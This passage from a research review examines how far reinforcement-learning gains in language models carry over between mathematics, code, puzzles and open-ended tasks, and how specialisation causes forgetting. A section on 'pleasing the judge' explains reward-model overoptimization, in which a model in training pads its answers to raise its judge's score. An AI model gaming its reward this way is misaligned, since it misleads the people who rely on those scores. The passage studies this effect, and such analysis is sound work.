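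The third copy also shows a flaw in the index, which divides by the gain in mathematics and so can give a model a higher score because it learned less from its training. This copy gained so little in mathematics that its score for other reasoning is 741, nearly nine times that of the copy trained with reinforcement learning.

The non-reasoning index also depends heavily on one benchmark, CoQA, which tests conversation about a text. The CoQA score rose from 10.0 to 28.2 after reinforcement learning. The index after this training is 29, but it drops to 5 without CoQA.

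The gains are steadier when measured in percentage points. Without ACPBench, reinforcement learning still raised the other reasoning scores by an average of 9.5 points, while imitation raised them by 0.9. Performance outside mathematics did improve, but by far less than the index implies.

### Eighteen models and three controlled runs

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open models that had gone through reinforcement learning with their starting models on 16 benchmarks. These covered mathematics, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes law, finance and medicine. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere.

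Individual models' results varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domain, and six improved outside it. Because the averages count every question equally, a single large benchmark can determine whether a model's average rises or falls. One model trained on code rose from 11% to 80% on school arithmetic and from 23% to 76% at checking claims against tables. But its out-of-domain average fell by 23 points because its score on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, dropped from 62% to 18%.

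That model started as a specialised coding model, yet before this training it solved only 0.5% of the simple Python problems in a benchmark called MBPP. Much of its improvement to 77% therefore probably came from learning how to present an answer.

The public models also differ in their data and training methods, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. They then used reinforcement learning to train one version on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive subjects, with 40,000 problems each.

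| Benchmark | Starting score | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| MBPP (coding) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
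| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Training on mathematics improved both coding scores by about four points. It left performance in law unchanged, had mixed effects in medicine and lowered performance in finance by seven points. The transfer from code to mathematics was much less clear, although the public models trained only on code gained an average of 15 points in mathematics. Performance in finance fell most after training on knowledge-intensive problems, so the decline isn't specific to training on mathematics or code.

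Further training on mathematics increased both the gain in mathematics and the loss elsewhere. After 100 steps, the model had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5.

Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and again found a gap of about five points between mathematics and other domains. They take this as evidence that limited transfer is inherent in the method. But Llama improved by 1.4 points outside mathematics, whereas the original model got worse. Llama's score on MedQA rose from 20% to 54%, while its score on MBPP fell from 56% to 40%, the reverse of the usual pattern. A score of 20% is about what guessing would give, so Llama may already have known some of the medicine and learned only how to use or state it.

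### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Huan and colleagues disagree with Hu and colleagues in large part because the two studies used different tests. Huan and colleagues' non-reasoning benchmarks include no law or finance. Where the studies overlap, their findings are similar. Mathematics training improved coding in both, and Huan and colleagues' model gained only 2.6 points on medical exams.

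The starting models also had different amounts of room to improve. On MATH-500, Huan and colleagues' model rose from 60.4% to 87.8%, while Hu and colleagues' small model rose from 84.2% to 87.1%. The small model had already learned much of its reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. If better reasoning helps with coding or science, its starting scores in those subjects would already have included most of that benefit.

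Model size may also matter, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store far fewer facts about medicine than one with 14 billion, and careful reasoning can't make up for facts a model never learned. However, neither study varied size while keeping everything else the same.

Averaging relative changes instead of point changes can turn a loss into a gain. Suppose a model's score rises from 10 to 20 on one test and falls from 80 to 60 on another. It has lost five points on average, but its average relative change is a gain of 37.5%. In Hu and colleagues' data, the average out-of-domain result across 17 models is likewise a gain of 56% in relative terms but a loss of about three points in absolute terms. This leaves out an 18th model, whose relative figure is impossible given the underlying scores.

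Learning the answer format affects the results of both studies. It makes transfer look large when the base model doesn't at first answer in the expected format, and it can make transfer look negative when training replaces a format that worked. Researchers could reduce this problem by first teaching the starting model each test's format, or by having people check a sample of the answers that the scoring program rejected.

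### Transfer between mathematics, code and puzzles

Even among tasks that a program can check, skill transfers better in some directions than in others. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code or logic puzzles. They ran each experiment on a base model and on an "instruct" version already trained to follow instructions.

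Mathematics training raised the base model's average on puzzles from 9% to 24% but lowered its average on coding from 67% to 61%. The two coding scores moved in opposite directions, with HumanEval rising from 70% to 82% and MBPP falling from 65% to 39%. A general decline in programming ability should have lowered both. The MBPP prompts contained three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts contained none, so the model may have lost some of its ability to use examples. Li and colleagues also found that using a different prompt layout in testing than in training could greatly reduce scores.

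The learning could be narrow. Training on general mathematics problems did not improve the base model's score on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The score stayed near zero because the model often failed to use every number exactly once. Training on Countdown itself raised that score to 77% and the MATH-500 score from 56% to 67%, but reduced the HumanEval score from 70% to 24%.

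Training on code made the base model worse on four of five mathematics and puzzle tests but improved the instruct version on four of the five. The base model's scores fell partly because it stopped giving answers in a format the scoring program could read. Earlier training in following instructions may therefore prevent some of the decline, although this comparison comes from only one family of models.

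In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) present a collection of more than 100 generators that can produce unlimited problems. When they trained a model with three billion parameters on games, its algebra score rose from 24% to 46%. When they trained on some games and tested on others, the score rose only from 0% to 3%. The larger gain in algebra is surprising because algebra would seem to be more distant from the training games than other games are.

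In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in Qwen3-4B-Base. They used reinforcement learning to train four copies of the model, each on 5,000 problems from a different domain. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Training data | MATH-500 | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
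| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every kind of training improved mathematics scores by at least 18 points, and logic problems helped almost as much as mathematics problems did. But the model made large gains in logic or puzzles only when it trained on that same kind of problem. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model had seen a lot of mathematics in pre-training, so any training in reasoning could bring that ability out. It had seen much less material like the logic problems and puzzles, so it had to learn those skills directly.

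The science results call for more caution, because part of the gain probably comes from learning to state a choice. The test was GPQA, which is multiple-choice with four options. The models scored about 10% before mathematics training and only 20% after it, both below the 25% expected from guessing.

The order of training also affected whether mathematics helped or harmed performance in science. A model trained on science and then mathematics lost 12.9 points in science, but one trained on mathematics first ended 2.5 points higher in science than a model trained on science alone. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic in one run scored 95% in logic, compared with 88% for a model trained on logic alone, but its mathematics score was about two points lower.

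### Skill added or skill drawn out

If training on puzzles can improve a model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics can, the training may be drawing out an ability the model already had. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues tested this idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from them.

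The model began to write out its reasoning as program code more often, which already tended to go with correct answers in this model. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama. Similarly, in Reasoning Gym, training on generated mathematics problems improved a Qwen model's score on a standard mathematics test by 9.7 points, but a Llama model's by only 1.1. Most of the controlled experiments on mathematics and code used Qwen models, so their results may not apply to other families.

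Even when the reward depends on the answers, the kind of reward can matter little. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on chat prompts, with a second model scoring the answers, improved performance on mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models by *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than the models they were trained from when each had a single attempt, but fewer when each had many. This suggests that training made correct solutions more frequent without enabling the models to solve new problems, and may even have left them unable to solve some problems they could solve before.

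The measured benefit of training depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 81%. With 1,000 attempts, the model would almost certainly succeed with or without the training. The fivefold increase in reliability is valuable in practice, but the model could already solve the problem before training.

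Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, think training can go further than Yue and colleagues found. They trained a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, whose original training data are public, on four kinds of logic puzzle with no mathematics. They then gave it 32 attempts at each of 100 very hard mathematics problems.

| Stage | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
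|---|---|
| Starting model | 16 |
| After imitating a stronger model's puzzle solutions | 23 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles | 29 |
| After reinforcement learning with a bonus for novelty | 36 |

The last two rows are alternatives that both start from the imitation stage. The novelty bonus rewarded correct answers whose reasoning the model had been unlikely to produce before reinforcement learning.

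To find out what had carried over, Maniparambil and colleagues trained a classifier to label each part of the model's reasoning as, for example, calculating, checking, proposing an idea or backtracking. The starting model rarely checked its work on the hard mathematics problems. After imitating the puzzle solutions, it checked its work about four times per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning then doubled the length of its unbroken runs of calculating and checking, but made it propose tentative ideas 70% less often and backtrack 80% less often. The novelty bonus restored much of this flexibility, which would explain why the model solved more problems.

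This is some of the best evidence for a skill that transfers between distant tasks, because it identifies habits that puzzles and mathematics share. It agrees with Thorndike and Woodworth's conclusion that practice helps where two tasks have elements in common, and it is another case in which imitation transferred well. But each stage raised the number of problems solved by only six or seven out of 100, so much of the difference between consecutive stages could be due to chance. And 32 attempts are too few to show that the starting model could never have solved the new problems.

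Maniparambil and colleagues think the puzzles taught the model to search and check more effectively using mathematical knowledge from its earlier training, rather than teaching it any new mathematics. If so, the training added better habits and helped the model use what it already knew. Those habits could then improve its performance in many familiar subjects, but would do little in a subject it knows nothing about.

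The choice of reward can determine whether a skill carries over. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to find counterexamples to false theorems. Before training, the model recognised 27% of true theorems as true. After training by imitation alone, it recognised none, because the training examples included only false theorems and the model offered a counterexample to every theorem it was given.

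Reinforcement learning also used only false theorems, yet it repaired the damage. When the model earned a reward only for an example that made the theorem's conclusion false, it recognised 65% of true theorems. When it also earned partial credit, such as for an example that met the theorem's conditions, it recognised 34%. Both versions found valid counterexamples for half of the false theorems in the test, so this difference did not show in their scores on the trained task. Reinforcement learning also improved results on ordinary mathematics tests not used in training.

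### Tools and larger models

Some skills may transfer well because they are useful in many subjects. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models write and run Python code while solving mathematics problems, then tested them on science questions, problems that apply theorems, and a broad set of questions from the web.

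For a model with 32 billion parameters, the average on these three tests rose from 51.8 without the tool to 62.0 after training with it. Before this training, being able to run code lowered the model's average to 46.6, so the training evidently taught it how and when to use a program. A model that has learned to solve equations with code can, for example, use the same method to find the pressures of gases in a chemical reaction. Two of the three tests still involve a good deal of calculation, so these results are weaker evidence about subjects where programs are less useful.

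These studies don't clearly show how transfer changes with model size. Their largest models have 32 billion parameters, and many of the controlled experiments used seven billion or fewer. Chen and colleagues found a gain of 10.2 points at 32 billion parameters and 8.5 points at seven billion. But of the six models trained with reinforcement learning in Huan and colleagues' comparison, only the one with 32 billion parameters got worse on non-reasoning tasks. Hernandez and colleagues found that larger networks transfer more from text to Python, but this may not apply here because it concerns pre-training. To settle the question, researchers would need to train several sizes of the same model on mathematics alone and test them all on subjects such as law and medicine.

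## Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones?

Training a language model on checkable tasks, whose results a program can mark right or wrong, also makes it somewhat better at open-ended tasks such as giving advice or writing an essay, where quality is a matter of judgement. But in a controlled comparison, models improved far more at these tasks when they practised on open-ended requests and another model scored their answers. Researchers disagree about whether open-ended skills will eventually catch up with checkable ones or level off below them.

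### Why an automatic check matters

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt. If a model tries 10,000 problems 16 times each, a program that takes a tenth of a second per answer can score all 160,000 answers in about four and a half hours. A person who takes five minutes per answer would need more than 13,000 hours, or over six years of full-time work. The program also gives the same answer the same score every time, which people often don't.

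In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicts that AI will first automate the work whose results are easiest to verify. He argues that ordinary software automated jobs like bookkeeping because programmers could write down every step. Neural networks learn the steps through training, but training needs a measure of success. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each one.

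A mathematics problem meets all three conditions, but a company's five-year strategy meets none. The company can't go back and try another strategy, each attempt takes five years, and profits also depend on rivals and luck. Karpathy thinks a model can improve at such work only by imitating people or generalising from other training, and he doesn't expect much from either. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he said of current models, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*.

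In a 2026 talk, published with an AI-written summary as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy added that a model's strengths also depend on what its developers choose to train. His example is GPT-4's improvement at chess, which may have come from extra chess games in the training data. This makes his original claim harder to test, because developers have spent heavily on mathematics and code, which are also easy to check. Rapid progress in those fields therefore doesn't show how much the checking contributed. Measuring that would require varying the reward while keeping the amount of training the same.

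### Scoring what a program cannot check

Developers have two main substitutes for an automatic check. One is a *rubric*, a list of written criteria that a person or a model can mark as met or not met. A rubric for advice about chest pain might give 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other medicines and 2 for avoiding jargon. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 7 out of 10 points, or a reward of 0.7.

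*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a seven-billion-parameter model. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, it scored roughly 30% higher in relative terms than a model whose reward was a single overall rating from a judge. HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, so the test favoured a model trained to meet written criteria.

The other substitute is a *learned judge*, usually a *reward model*. This is a network trained on pairs of answers for which people, or sometimes another model, have chosen the better one. It gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores so that

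P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

fits those choices as closely as possible. If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Once trained, it can score millions of new answers without a correct answer to compare them with.

Both methods let a model practise open-ended tasks, but the reward only estimates quality. Rumours circulated in 2025 that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that would make reinforcement learning work in every field. By spring 2026 nothing concrete had come of the rumours, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*.

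### Separating the prompts from the reward

Comparisons between training on mathematics and training on chat usually change both the prompts and the way answers are scored. *Where and What to Reward?* varies the two separately, using copies of Qwen3-4B-Base that were each trained on 5,000 prompts with the same learning algorithm and number of passes through the data. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions from several subjects (mostly scientific and technical), or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with a known correct one, or from a reward model with eight billion parameters.

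The two chat benchmarks in the table, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, report how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one from an older version of GPT-4. The judge was a language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct.

| Prompts | Scored by | MATH-500 | HumanEval (coding) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
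| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of prompts and reward made little difference to performance in mathematics and coding. The model trained on chat did almost as well in mathematics as the one trained on mathematics, although only 4.4% of its prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. It learned more than the answer format, since the share of MATH-500 problems it got wrong through faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, while formatting errors were rare before and after. Training with the verifier had a small advantage on the hardest competition problems, where the model trained on mathematics scored 14.3% and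 the one trained on chat 11.7%.

Chat scores depended on both the prompts and the source of the reward. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were mathematics problems, perhaps because answers to a mathematics problem differ mainly in whether they are correct. The same change added 12.7 points with web questions. Replacing mathematics prompts with chat prompts while keeping the reward model added 26.9 points.

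Training on mathematics with a verifier improved open-ended conversation, though less than training on chat with the reward model did. It raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, which is 45% of the gain from chat training. On Arena-Hard, its gain was 71% of the gain from chat training. The paper's conclusion that gains in open-ended conversation require a reward model is therefore too strong.

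However, some of this apparent transfer probably came from learning to finish an answer. The starting model was a base model, and a quarter of its Arena-Hard answers ran on until they reached the length limit. After training on mathematics, only 3% did. The researchers also repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation:

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
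|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Chat with a reward model | 35.1 | 45.9 |

For Llama, training on mathematics produced only 17% of the AlpacaEval gain that chat training did, and 6% of the Arena-Hard gain. If this result is typical, training on checkable tasks does little to improve the conversation of a model that can already answer prompts.

The amount of training also mattered more for chat than for math. With 1,000 chat prompts, the Qwen model scored 76.4 on MATH-500, not far below its score with 5,000. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 61.2 with 5,000. The runs with more prompts also had more training steps, so either could explain the increase.

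Training a model on mathematics with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model gave good results in both areas. The model scored 83.2 on MATH-500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, although it scored only 48.8 on AlpacaEval. When chat training came first, the mathematics stage reduced the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, which is negative backward transfer from a checkable task to an open-ended one.

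The main pattern also appeared in the largest model in the study, a Qwen model with eight billion parameters, but it may not hold in larger ones. The results also may not apply to work that takes many steps, because all the tests involved a single reply without extended reasoning.

### Pleasing the judge

A model trained with a reward model is rewarded for high scores, whether or not its answers are good. Suppose the people whose comparisons trained the reward model slightly preferred long answers, because these were often more thorough. The reward model may learn to favour length itself. The model in training can then raise its score by padding its answers, and it pads them more as training continues.

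*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so a large reward model stood in for them, and its choices served as training data for smaller reward models. When the researchers optimised a language model against one of the smaller ones, that judge's scores kept rising. The large model's scores rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the true gain followed the formula

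gain = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where *d* measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β depend on the judge. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at about 1.4 when *d* is 2.7. By the time *d* reaches 7.4, the model is no better than when it started, though its judge rates it higher than ever. Larger reward models postponed the decline.

*Where and What to Reward?* checked for such effects in several ways. Training on chat made answers longer, with a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval, compared with about 440 for models trained with a verifier. But AlpacaEval already corrects for length, and after a similar correction for length and formatting on Arena-Hard, the chat-trained model still scored 77.0, compared with 62.8 for the mathematics-trained one.

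A second judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also scored the answers. With this judge, the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score dropped from 61.2 to 21.9, and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9 to 8.9. The chat-trained model still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 31 points to 13. The advantage of chat training is therefore probably real, but its size depends on the judge. The reward model and both judges are language models, so they may share preferences that people don't have, and no people compared the answers.

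### Code that passes its tests

In software, researchers can compare an automatic check with human judgement of the same work. A project's tests show whether new code does what it should. Its maintainers also want the code to be readable and to come with documentation and tests.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, checked both whether an agent's code passed tests and whether it was good enough to add to a project (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts. METR then examined 15 submissions against a rubric covering core function, tests, documentation, formatting and other aspects of code quality, and found that none was good enough to add to the project unchanged.

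Four of those 15 had passed the projects' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had an error in its core function that the projects' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each one, which is less than the whole task took, so the agent had done useful work. The sample is small, though, and METR's staff judged the work, not the projects' maintainers.

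METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), removed both weaknesses. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pieces of code without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The code came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports where a bug counts as fixed if the code passes the tests.

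Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also had them review code by human developers that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of it. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on automatic tests. Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the code that passed the tests.

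This doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises code after a review. METR thinks that better instructions could solve many of the problems. If so, the models failed partly because they lacked information about what the maintainers wanted, just as the spam filter had no information that Bob wanted newsletters.

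The trend over time would be more informative about transfer, because the two scores should rise together if skill at passing tests carried over fully. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this difference depends on which models are included. Among models that were the best available when they came out, it was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero. There is good evidence of a gap between the two standards, but little evidence that it was growing.

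### One curve or a lower plateau

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from mid-2026, argues that every capability the company can measure, including code quality and success at open-ended tasks, has followed the same upward curve, which has not yet flattened. This is part of its case that AI may eventually design and train its own successors.

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier result | Later result | Who or what judged it |
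|---|---|---|---|
| How much Claude could speed up code that trains a small model | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) | A timer and correctness checks |
| Success at employees' most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May 2026) | A Claude model |
| How often Claude chose a better next step than a researcher who was about to take a detour | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | A Claude model that saw how the session ended |

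All three results improved, but it is hard to say that they follow the same curve, because a speed-up has no fixed upper limit and a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Both open-ended measures also rely on one Claude model judging another. The second result counts a session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections, so the success rate can depend on the kind of work employees choose to give Claude. For the third, Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general.

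The philosopher Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, thinks forecasters often misunderstand what research involves. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an August 2026 interview, covers 14 common mistakes. The first is assuming AI research is just hill-climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that raise a score.

Anthropic comes close to that assumption. The company argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. As an example, it describes agents that studied an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed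 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work.

The agents designed all their own experiments, which is more than ordinary hill-climbing requires. But people had chosen the problem and created the scoring, which turned an open question into a checkable one. The agents' solution also didn't transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic releases. The example doesn't show whether a model could have recognised that the problem was worth solving, or noticed that a high score would mean less than it seemed to.

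If hill-climbing is only part of research and the rest depends on judgement that doesn't transfer from checkable practice, AI could become superb at running experiments but plateau at a much lower level in choosing which ones to run. Anthropic accepts this possibility. It reports large gaps in Claude's choice of goals and says that more data and computing power may not produce a great researcher's judgement. It considers a stall unlikely because it has seen no sign of progress slowing. It also suggests that models may eventually acquire research judgement, as they did the ability to explain jokes.

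The success of reward models gives Anthropic's position some support, since it means a model can practise at least some tasks that no program can check. But those reward models learned from many choices between finished answers. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was good, so there are far fewer examples for training a model to judge directions.

METR's results are consistent with open-ended skills improving at a similar pace but from a lower level. METR observed that agents made decent but incomplete progress on documentation and other qualities that tests don't measure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in several fields, though with very different time horizons. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which often involves other people and has no automatic measure of success.

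### Work that is hard to simulate

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (November 2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee tries to explain why AI has transformed programming and mathematics but not law, architecture or sales. Other people are central to his argument, which borrows the idea of the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of skill when a robot trained in simulation moves to the real world. The gap is small for walking, because a floor doesn't react to the robot. It is larger for hammering, because a small error in simulating the forces between hand and hammer can lead the robot to learn a technique that fails in practice.

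Lee thinks board games and programming are like walking. A game's rules are the same in training and in a match, and a programming language works the same way in an exercise as in a company's software. Mathematics became similar once models could write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Most office work is more like hammering, because it involves clients, colleagues and opponents, whose reactions nobody can simulate accurately. Lee therefore doesn't expect the massive disruption of other professions that many people predict for 2027 or 2028.

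Lee's argument adds a requirement to Karpathy's. Even with a perfect judge of a lawyer's letters, a model couldn't practise negotiating without an opponent who responds as a real one would. Lee's argument also explains why software is only partly like a board game, since practice exercises reproduce exactly how a program runs but not a maintainer's review of it.

The best reply is that a model may not need to practise with simulated people, because it has already learned a lot about people from text. The chat-trained models in *Where and What to Reward?* improved at open-ended requests without simulating anyone. If Anthropic's figures are right, success at open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months of real work, where requests were often vague and conditions could change. This reply is stronger for tasks that end with a document than for tasks that depend on how someone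 responds over weeks. And most of Anthropic's evidence comes from software, where Lee already expects good transfer.

The modest effect on other professions would follow from Lee's argument, but it could also be because many people in them have barely used the best models. Karpathy estimated in October 2026 that about 20 million people use the most advanced models professionally in fields such as programming and mathematics, while one to two billion use free tools for simpler tasks, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. He also said that most professionals still see only a modest benefit. A fair test would give lawyers and architects the same models and as much experience with them as programmers have had, then ask their clients to judge the work.

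## When does a specialised model beat a general one, and what does specialising cost?

Specialised models tend to beat general ones when the task is narrow and stable, when it depends on data unlike ordinary text, or when limits on speed or cost rule out a large model. On tasks that depend on reasoning in ordinary language, newer general models have often overtaken specialised ones. Specialising can damage a model's other skills.

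### How a network forgets

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how a neural network can forget one task when it learns another. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the network uses the same parameters for many skills.

Suppose a network has two parameters, *w*₁ and *w*₂. On the old task it outputs *w*₁ + *w*₂, on the new task it outputs *w*₁, and the right answer to both is 1. Training on the old task has left both parameters at 0.5. The developer now trains the network on the new task alone, and each step halves the gap between its output and 1.

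| Stage | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | New task's output | Old task's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After one step | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| After many steps | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| After training on both tasks together | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The new training doesn't count error on the old task, so it can change *w*₁ in ways that spoil the old answer. The last row shows that the network has enough capacity for both tasks, but training finds weights that work for both only if it still includes the old task.

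In this example, how much the network forgets depends on how far it moves from where it started. Before the new training, the old task's error is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and a very small step does almost no harm. But the squared error on the old task is 0.0625 when *w*₁ has moved by 0.25, and four times as much when it has moved by 0.5.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

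The same idea seems to hold for language models, if distance means how much their answers change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained some copies to imitate example answers and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for correct answers. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare the two methods at equal skill on the new task. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and coding.

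Reinforcement learning barely changed scores on the old tasks, but imitation lowered them substantially. The loss was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large drop elsewhere. These results agree with Huan and colleagues' comparison of the two methods.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from the *KL divergence* between the original model and the trained one. For a single prompt, this is

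sum over all answers *y* of P(*y*) × log(P(*y*) / Q(*y*)),

where P(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, and Q(*y*) is the probability that the trained model does. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the trained model rarely gives answers that the original gave often. They averaged it over prompts from the new task, so predicting the damage to old skills required no data from the old tasks.

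One of their experiments shows why the two kinds of training differ. A small network had to tell whether a picture showed an even or an odd digit, and any even digit counted as correct if the digit in the picture was even. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers, in which the picture shows a 4 and the network considers only three answers.

| Answer | Original network | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
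|---|---|---|---|
| "4" (counts as correct) | 60% | 73.5% | 2% |
| "8" (counts as correct) | 20% | 24.5% | 96% |
| "7" (wrong) | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.30 | 2.19 |

Both trained networks are right 98% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards "4" and "8" equally, so it keeps the original three-to-one ratio between them and only takes probability away from the wrong answer. Imitation trains the network to match its examples, which here happened to label every even digit "8", so the network had to stop answering "4", even though "4" was also correct and was originally the more likely answer.

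In the experiment, the network had also learned to recognise clothing, and the researchers tracked how much of that it forgot. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the parameters had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

To test whether moving further causes more forgetting or is only correlated with it, Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the distance directly. They worked out which correct labels would move the small network least and trained it to imitate those. It forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. In another test, a network that imitated the answers of one trained by reinforcement learning forgot no more than its teacher had. How much a network forgets through imitation therefore depends on which answers it imitates.

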